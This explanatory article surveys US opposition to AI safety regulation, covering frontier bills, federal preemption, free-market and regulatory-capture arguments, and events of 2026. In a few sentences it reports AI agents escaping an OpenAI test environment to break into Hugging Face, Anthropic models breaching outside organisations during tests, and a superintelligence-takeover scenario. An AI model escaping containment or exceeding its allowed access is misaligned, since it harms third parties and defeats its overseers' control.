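# Political and ideological motives behind opposition to AI safety regulation and advocacy

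## What is being opposed, and by whom

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to persuade governments, companies or the public to guard against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Most proposals concern frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. In the United States, these proposals have met organised opposition since about 2024, first in state legislatures and then in Congress, the White House and election campaigns.

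Neither the opponents nor the advocates form a single bloc. NPR's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), described many perspectives rather than two sides. Some of the confusion arises because people use the word "opposition" for hostility to four different things: binding rules on frontier developers, having separate state laws instead of one national law, a slowdown of AI development, and the advocates themselves.

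### Four objects of opposition

Binding rules, such as those proposed in the FRONTIER Act now before Congress, would place legal duties on frontier developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would cover any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of every new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly independent audit. The very largest would have to retain a licensed outside verifier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is 50 deaths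 or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

A politician can reject one set of binding rules and still want his state to legislate. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, for example, vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025.

The central issue in the dispute over state laws is federal preemption, in which a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to stop states from regulating catastrophic risk from frontier models, but he supports binding federal duties as lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who wrote a frontier AI bill, opposes broad preemption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States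 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

A slowdown is yet another demand, and people can want rules without wanting one. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office that America needs both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries", which is a reason to regulate the AI race but not to leave it.

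Finally, some opposition targets the advocates themselves. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It supports the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, but it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had championed the law, largely because he had pushed for a tougher version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

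### The bills and the fight over preemption

The first big contest was over California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have made them legally liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, saying it singled out models for their size and cost regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers.

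New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and cut the penalties. CNBC noted that these changes brought the law closer to California's and won over Leading the Future. Hochul signed the act that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed their own frontier AI bill, SB 315, in the spring of 2026.

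In Utah, by contrast, Fiefia's bill, HB 286, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate under pressure from the White House. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". Fiefia unseated a state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

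In Congress, supporters of preemption have tried several routes and failed on each. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That November House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that Republicans were looking at the annual defence bill instead (report reproduced by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, 2025). S&P Global (2025) reported on 2 December that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce all backed a moratorium. Negotiators still dropped the language from the defence bill, according to the journalist Michael Jones.

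Trump then acted on his own, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A photograph in the *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) shows Cruz and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, beside him at the signing. Trump directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and he cut off states with "onerous" laws from certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already displaces conflicting state laws of the kind Colorado had passed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends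 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which combined federal duties on frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to take the preemption out. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them, a split that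 is hard to reconcile with treating preemption as a simple left–right question.

Readers of the draft disagreed about which state laws it would override. The Examiner wrote that it would not override laws such as the one in Illinois, but lawyers at DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought it could displace all three state frontier laws. On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, and were clearer about its scope. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause was aimed at.

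By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI rules. Democrats had won both chambers in November, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the clause to "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal one and only weaker laws would be preempted. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, citing Politico, reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. It also described a new fight over the defence bill, this time about exports of AI chips to China. Keith reported that at a Washington panel on 1 December, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did not expect a president to sign one in that time.

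### September 2026

OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that in July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

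On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years building models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that executives and senior researchers voice fears in private that they tone down for the press. *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* (Yeni Şafak) reports that his proposed remedies included agreements between rival companies on the pace of development and a temporary industry-wide ban on some advances in capability. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had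 no plan yet.

Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

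The backlash was quick. Critics on X called the people giving warnings "doomers", a hostile label for those who warn of AI catastrophe. They tied these people to the "woke left" and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good and is a major source of funds and staff for AI safety work. Some critics also attacked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and might supply the outside evaluators Amodei had in mind. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

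These details come from Johnston (2026), *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, which is the fullest account so far but a partisan one. With the help of AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts, sorted them into nine lines of attack, and found that each line spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups close to the industry. Johnston infers that industry insiders and their political allies largely drove the campaign, but his data do not fully support this inference. He picked the accounts because they were pushing the message, so the counts cannot show what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. A spike after a post with 173 million views would also be expected whether the critics were spontaneous or organised. He also found heavy posting by commentators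 with no known ties to the industry, and by a few on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype.

### The main camps

Free-market think tanks such as the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute defend permissionless innovation, the principle that people may build and sell new technology without prior approval and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. Technology investors, most prominently Andreessen Horowitz, fund candidates who favour a single, light national framework, and several accuse the big AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. The Trump administration has fought state AI laws in Republican Utah as well as Democratic Colorado and argues that American leadership depends on a light national standard. Some AI companies and executives, including the search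 company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have put money into Leading the Future, while Anthropic has argued that governments should be able to block dangerous AI. The Next Web noted this split in *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). Religious critics, the best known being the investor Peter Thiel, fear that alarm about AI will become the pretext for a world government, which Thiel associates with the Antichrist. Scholars who doubt the risk think that the catastrophe scenarios rest on weak evidence or on a mistaken idea of what AI systems can do, and many want strict rules against harms that AI already causes.

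### Reason, interest and imputed motive

A stated reason is the reason a person gives for a position. An interest is what that person stands to gain or lose from the outcome, whether or not it affects their thinking. An imputed motive is one that someone else attributes to them for holding the position.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, argues for a single national standard. He says conflicting state requirements are very expensive for companies, especially small ones, and may drive some services out of some states. His members have an obvious interest in this, since fewer rules mean lower costs. But neither his speeches nor the association's membership list can establish the motive imputed to him, that he talks about consistency in order to get weak rules. At the December panel, he said that preemption "for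 its own sake is not really an objective".

Even if someone established the association's motive, its argument about cost would be no better or worse. Rejecting a claim because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, and knowing who funds the association is a good reason to check that figure. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out. Those assumptions are the weakness, and the number would be just as doubtful if a disinterested professor had made them.

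Coxon's motives matter because he reported what colleagues say in private, which outsiders cannot verify, so they have to rely partly on his honesty. He anticipated doubts about his motives by writing that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He gave up his job, and a senior colleague who stayed agreed with him in public. These facts count in his favour, but they don't show that the colleagues' fears are well founded.

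People's interests can also match their beliefs without having produced them. Someone who thinks AI is safe and useful will tend to invest in AI companies, and someone who thinks it may kill everyone will tend to look for work at a safety organisation. Each then has a financial or career stake in an opinion they already held. In September 2026 critics accused the safety groups of running a paid influence campaign, and Johnston replied that the charge applied equally to the accusers. Even if both were right about the money, that would not settle whether frontier models are dangerous. Showing that someone's position is driven by an interest rather than the stated reason requires different evidence, chiefly how they act when the two conflict.

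## The free-market objection to regulating AI in advance

The most fully developed case against AI regulation predates ChatGPT. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, has argued for freedom to innovate for 34 years, and the second edition of his book *Permissionless Innovation* came out in 2016. "Permissionless innovation is just about freedom," he said in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. Thierer was making this case before the AI boom, and investors with large stakes in AI now make it too.

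He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which governments restrict a technology that may cause serious harm until there is good evidence that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, the classic version, called for precautionary measures even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Each principle sets what the law does by default while nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is.

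### The premises

In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer begins by arguing that the law should presume an innovation innocent, whereas precaution treats it as "guilty until proven innocent". Anyone who says an AI system is dangerous would have to show it with a risk analysis that counts the harm a restriction would do as well as the harm it would prevent. Presuming innocence does not make AI safe, and the case for it rests on further claims about regulators, markets and courts.

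One free-market argument against regulating AI in advance draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it is local or hard to put into words. In his view, prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it, while a central planner who tries to collect it will miss most of it. By the same reasoning, an official who writes rules for AI in advance cannot know how people will use it or how it will fail. Thierer expects such rules to forbid some harmless things and to miss harms that nobody foresaw, because "only experience and experimentation reveal certain problems."

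He has some historical support. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to build their capacity to regulate AI, yet they agree that governments have been terrible at predicting technology. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

The knowledge problem is a weaker objection to rules that require companies to publish information, such as California's SB 53, because these rules reduce the problem. A handful of companies know how they train their frontier models, and market prices don't reveal it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who supports permissionless innovation for most AI, concedes in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) that AI companies have no clear business reason to disclose some facts about training that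 policymakers probably need.

Free-market writers also stress the unseen losses from delay. The nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat contrasted the visible effects of a policy with what never happens because of it. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* applies the contrast to AI, describing a young person who gives up on science and a founder who tries something less productive, without anyone learning what they would have made. Thierer's "ultimate example" is nuclear power, which he says excessive precaution has all but ended. Winter and Bullock largely accept the example. They think air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear energy would have saved.

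Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made an extreme version of this argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023) and, as 404 Media reported, concluded that impeding AI "is a form of murder". He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and listed existential risk, the precautionary principle, tech ethics and risk management among them. The firm was still promoting the essay on 1 January 2026, when it reposted its founders' conversation about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

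Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) replied that the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX, was then showing the results of pursuing growth while ignoring risk management. That comparison proves little about AI. The more serious problem is that Andreessen counts the people who would die because a medicine was delayed but not the people whom a hasty release would kill.

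On this view, officials have their own reasons to prefer delay. They face hearings and headlines if they approve a product that kills people, but few complaints if they hold back one that would have saved more people, because nobody can identify those who died without it. Old rules also tend to remain in force. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by Deloitte consultants, who found that the US government had never updated 68 percent of its regulations. But American officials have not generally been cautious about AI. Governor Hochul pressed for a weaker RAISE Act before she signed it, and the White House helped defeat Utah's bill.

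Enforcement raises a worry about surveillance. Many proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, use a computing threshold, and Thierer calls the effort to limit computing power a "war on computation". A company that wants to comply can report its own training runs, but to catch one that hides them, a government would need to know who owns the chips and what those chips are running. A worldwide halt would require that knowledge about every country and a readiness to act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, has argued in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that defy a global ban. The worry about surveillance is therefore a strong reason to oppose a halt, but a much weaker reason to oppose the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties fall on a few very large companies that are easy to find.

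The campaign for a "right to compute" aims to block such controls through state law. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, allows the state to restrict the private use of computers for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act puts Thierer's burden of proof into law, though a court could still find that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest.

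Free-market writers say that existing law can deal with harm once it happens. Thierer lists lawsuits for injury and breach of contract, class actions, product recalls and consumer protection law, and he thinks remedies after the fact are generally better than restraints beforehand. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects the courts to matter more for AI than they did for the internet, where American law shields websites from most suits over what their users post. In September 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that most of the protections software companies have enjoyed will not cover AI developers, and that some injury suits against them had already survived early attempts at dismissal.

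Thierer does allow exceptions. In the 2022 essay he reserved the strictest controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic *or* directly threatening to life and limb. In the R Street interview he gave a similar list but joined it with *and*. He was speaking off the cuff and may not have meant anything by the change, but much of the argument about existential risk depends on which version is right. If any one condition is enough, a merely possible AI catastrophe could justify precaution because it would be irreversible. If a harm has to meet all of them, it would also have to be probable and immediate, which few people claim of human extinction.

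### A break-even calculation

If delay costs lives, how large a cut in the risk would justify it? Suppose that each year of delay causes *B* deaths by holding back useful AI, that the delay lasts *T* years, and that an irreversible catastrophe would kill *L* people. Let *d* be the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of that catastrophe. The delay saves more lives than it costs when *d* × *L* is greater than *B* × *T*, so the break-even value is

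*d* = (*B* × *T*) / *L*

All the numbers below are invented. They assume that one year of delay costs 200,000 lives.

| Invented case | Deaths from the delay | Deaths in the catastrophe | Break-even cut in its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay, human extinction | 200,000 | 8 billion | 1 in 40,000 |
| Ten-year delay, human extinction | 2 million | 8 billion | 1 in 4,000 |
| One-year delay, engineered pandemic | 200,000 | 10 million | 1 in 50 |
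| One-week delay, engineered pandemic | about 3,850 | 10 million | 1 in 2,600 |

Even someone who accepts Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down kills people should therefore accept a one-year delay if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. For a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the delay would have to cut the chance by 800 times as much, or more than 1 in 50. The last row is closer to what American legislators have proposed. A rule that requires a company to publish documents may delay a model by only days or not at all, in which case the benefit lost to delay is negligible.

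People disagree most about *d*, which combines two estimates: how likely the catastrophe is without the delay, and what share of that likelihood the delay removes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent should favour the one-year delay if it removes more than a four-hundredth of the risk. Someone who puts it at one in a million should reject the delay even if it eliminates the risk, since it would save 8,000 lives on average and cause 200,000 deaths. The two could disagree about the delay while agreeing entirely about markets, regulators and the value of innovation.

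Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. In the formula, an infinite *L* reduces the break-even value to zero. Winter and Bullock find this argument sound in theory but doubt that it favours restriction. Powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research if democracies stopped. In that case, a delay could raise the total risk.

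Suppose, in the same example, that a year without advanced AI leaves humanity exposed to a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction from some other cause, which the AI would have averted. That adds 400,000 expected deaths from delay to the 200,000 already counted. For delay to save lives on balance, it now has to cut the risk from AI by more than 3 in 40,000. When the possible loss is this large, the yearly benefits of AI matter less than whether delay makes extinction more or less likely overall.

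Some libertarians would reject this calculation. If the freedom to build things is a right, adding up lives does not settle when the state may override it. Ball objects on more practical grounds that the inputs are guesses. He is willing to bet on his forecasts in financial markets, but he told 80,000 Hours that being 60 or 70 percent confident in a vision of the future is not enough to impose a policy on millions of people.

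Even so, Ball's own position depends on an estimate of this kind. His essay *2023*, about the views he formed that year, discusses Yudkowsky's scenario in which a superintelligent AI works out molecular engineering almost overnight and uses it to take over the world. Ball writes that if he thought this was possible, he "would support banning AI development too." He rejects the scenario partly on Hayek's grounds. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for instance, depends on know-how that no single employee holds and nobody could write down, and Ball argues that no amount of intelligence would let a machine deduce such knowledge from first principles.

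Hayek's argument thus implies limits on what AI can do, as well as on what regulators can. One reader commented on the essay that a takeover would not require such feats of deduction, only an AI that could do the work humans already do, including building chip-making machines. Ball's argument shows why a takeover might be slow, but it does not rule out AI systems acquiring the missing knowledge by working inside the companies that have it.

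### Errors that cannot be undone

Trial and error, which Thierer favors, works only if people can try again after a mistake. An engineer can study a collapsed bridge and build a better one, but nobody could learn from an error that killed everyone or permanently ended human control. To make this point, Winter and Bullock say that overregulation may have ruined nuclear power, but hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear bombs. They suspect that support for a hands-off approach usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubt that AI will ever become that powerful.

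Frazier would keep permissionless innovation for what he calls "Boring AI" and let regulators step in at the frontier only for "proven, empirical risks". He would also give AI laws an expiry date and require governments to collect data on whether they work. This approach suits harms that first appear on a small scale. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, people could investigate the failure and correct it. Nobody knows whether a far worse failure would come with similar warnings, and if it did not, the proof Frazier asks for would come too late.

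People who otherwise agree about much of this disagree about when to regulate. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, suggested passing rules a little early and revising them every year, as a software company improves a product after release. Winter and Bullock add that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. Ball replied to Wiblin that rules are hard to change once they exist. He argued that nobody could yet say whether future models would acquire new skills by processing far more text at once or by continually updating their own parameters. A model that learned continually from all its inputs would pose quite different risks, and a law written for one kind of model could lock in the wrong approach to the other.

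He does favour acting early against well-defined threats. Researchers know that quantum computers could break today's encryption, for example, and the US government has already set standards for replacements. He places some biosecurity and cybersecurity work in the same category.

A second reply to Thierer is that lawsuits deter a company only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage. It goes bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damages, and the victims bear the rest. Its owners therefore have too little reason to spend money on preventing the disaster, even if they are decent people and the courts work perfectly. Suing a criminal who misuses a model to cause harm doesn't help either. Ball mocked the idea in the interview: "the terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing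 them." He concluded that AI companies have some responsibility to mitigate well-known dangers themselves.

A libertarian could answer that developers should carry enough insurance to cover the damage. But a law requiring that insurance before release would itself regulate AI in advance, and no insurer could pay out after a global catastrophe.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a conservative version of this reply in the Washington Examiner. *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026) said that companies seeking profit will not reliably protect competition, privacy or civil liberties. Thayer compared AI with social media, where in his view late regulation let a few companies entrench themselves. His call for targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access is a reasonable alternative to Thierer's programme. He describes the libertarian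 position as "do nothing", which is unfair to Thierer, who relies on courts, recalls and consumer protection law, but fits Andreessen's view of deliberately slowing AI.

### The danger of a state that can stop AI

Libertarians answer these replies by arguing that regulation may be as dangerous as the risks it is meant to prevent, because a government able to stop AI development anywhere could also decide who may use AI and what it may output. Thierer wants AI to become a technology of freedom "and not one of control and repression", and some religious critics fear the same government power on a world scale. Ball argues more specifically that aligning a model requires its developer to choose the values it will follow, which involves moral and political judgements. He regards those choices as expression that the First Amendment protects, and he finds it hard to imagine "anything less American"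 than government control over them. He does not extend this protection to building data centres or running chips.

Events in 2026 made these fears more concrete. After contract talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it normally applies to Chinese companies suspected of spying. Ball, who had worked in the White House the year before, called this a nearly tyrannical attack on private property, according to The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026).

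In June the government went further. Ball (2026) describes in *Leviathan Waking* how Anthropic released Fable, a commercial version of its powerful Mythos model with strict safeguards. Officials learned of a way around some of the safeguards and demanded that the company withdraw the model. When Anthropic did not, the government barred all non-Americans from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check who was American, so it had to take both models offline for everyone. Ball complained that the government had published no text and that there was "no actual policy to criticize". He thought oversight had gone within weeks from implausibly lax to incomprehensibly strict.

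These episodes support the libertarian fear of the state, but they weaken the case for having no AI law. Officials did not need a safety statute to shut down a frontier model, because they already had powers over exports and defence suppliers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, about another White House intervention over Mythos, blamed the lack of legislation. The White House had no specific authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so, and Anthropic complied with a request it could in theory have ignored. Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Winter and Bullock had warned in April that an unprepared government might regulate in this clumsy way.

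They would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount on expertise and information while imposing very little on companies for now. A libertarian will doubt that officials can build up such a capacity without using it. The first draft of SB 1047 would have set up a body to oversee frontier developers, and Ball worried that other groups would take it over. In his view, teachers' unions, actors and therapists whose jobs AI threatens would press the body to protect them, and its work on catastrophic risk would suffer. He points out that Nevada and Illinois have already passed laws reserving mental health services for humans. Thierer similarly suspects large AI companies of using regulation to keep out competitors.

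### Disagreement inside the camp

Free-market writers disagree about how much regulation these arguments rule out. Andreessen opposes any slowing of AI, Thierer allows precaution in extreme cases, and a few writers reject even a single national rule. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball was then a fellow, stated its position in the title of a commentary, *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). The think tank published it shortly after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release.

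Ball changed his position while staying within the free-market camp. He attacked SB 1047 in February 2024, almost as soon as Wiener published the text, and softened only as the bill was amended. He thought its liability provisions were premature and disliked its use of computing power to decide which models to cover. About a month after the final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball tried it and concluded that AI was improving faster than he had assumed. In 2025 he supported SB 53, even though that bill still used a computing threshold. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, so new evidence does not fully explain his change of position. But he did revise his view of the risk when a model was better than he expected, which is consistent with his belief in learning from experience.

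In May 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly planning to vet frontier models before release, Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary system in which developers would let government experts test their models. In a discussion published by Lawfare, they also considered whether the United States would eventually license frontier models much as it licenses drugs. Willison (2026) also quotes Ball saying that AI companies have only a few months after releasing a model to earn good margins, and that every week of delay shortens that time. Ball later announced he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The job gives him a stake in the outcome, though he had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 before taking it.

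For the longer term, Ball has promoted private supervision, in which the government would license and oversee several competing organisations that inspect frontier developers. Like bank examiners, these inspectors would raise concerns even where a company had broken no rule. Ball developed the idea with Fathom, a non-profit that calls such bodies independent verification organisations. He hopes this would bring in technical skill the state lacks and keep a central regulator from becoming a weapon for other interests.

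Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, replied to Ball from a more free-market position. Under the usual proposal, companies that sign up gain a good reputation and sometimes legal protection. Stout objects that the verifiers would need licences, access to company secrets, and the power to compel disclosure and suspend certificates. He sees this as state oversight with new intermediaries. The companies would also pay the verifiers who judged them, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies, and a verifier might go easy on its clients to keep their business. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act's requirement that the largest developers retain a licensed verifier.

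Stout's larger complaint is that people talk about regulating "AI" as though it were one thing. He thinks the danger comes from particular capabilities and who has access to them. He wants lawmakers to write clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, and he suggests that companies might check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, as banks do. He also wants defensive AI to spread widely, so that many organisations can detect and resist attacks. He writes that "oversight becomes the risk" if concentrating it in a few licensed bodies slows that spread.

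This deals well with criminals who buy access to a dangerous model, although identity checks would bring back some of the surveillance that libertarians dislike. It does much less about accidents inside the companies. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests, so there was no customer to check.

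## The charge that safety rules protect large AI companies

Thierer's suspicion that large AI companies use regulation to keep out competitors is now one of the most common charges against AI safety advocacy. Critics say that safety rules would cost a rich company little but its smaller rivals a great deal, and that warnings of catastrophe persuade lawmakers to pass these rules. The charge appeals both to people who distrust big business and to people who distrust government.

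### Stigler, Yandle and Andreessen

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He concluded that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). A rule that shuts out competitors may be worth millions of dollars to each of a few companies, so they have good reason to lobby for it. The cost falls on millions of customers, each of whom loses too little to fight the rule. Dickinson, a law professor, adds that agencies often lack expertise and turn to the industry for guidance. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

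Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why rules that protect businesses often have sincere supporters too. His example was laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers because they sold more when the legal shops were shut. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons in public while the bootleggers profited. In a passage reproduced by Cafe Hayek (2025), Yandle wrote that industry wants protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a carefully built regulation can provide all this while citizens believe it exists only to serve them.

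In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It explains who supports a rule and why the rule survives, but not whether the rule is good. Sunday closing laws might reduce drunkenness no matter who profits from them. The theory also applies to people who want less regulation. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), another economist with long government experience reviewed the theory, applied it to the deregulation of the time and found the phenomenon "universal". A libertarian who sincerely believes in the freedom to innovate and an investor whose companies would avoid a cost can form the same kind of coalition.

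In June 2023 Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied the theory to people who warn about AI. His Baptists sincerely believe in existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. He writes that after the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, but the banks took over the resulting law and are now much larger. He concludes that big AI companies should be free to build as fast as they can but not allowed to achieve regulatory capture.

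Andreessen concedes that identifying people's motives does not answer their arguments. He also stretches Yandle's categories by saying that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. In notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs pointed out that one of the links Andreessen gave for this claim leads to a Stanford project that studied the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. Yandle's bootlegger profits from the law itself, whereas a university researcher earns the same salary whether or not Congress passes a law. The salary may still bias the researcher, just as his firm's many stakes in AI start-ups may bias Andreessen.

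### How a rule can weigh more on small companies

The economic argument rests on fixed costs, which do not grow with the size of the company. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, hire auditors and report incidents, and that this costs each company $10 million a year. The figures in the table are invented.

| Invented company | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, companies below $500 million exempt |
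|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | 20% | 0% |
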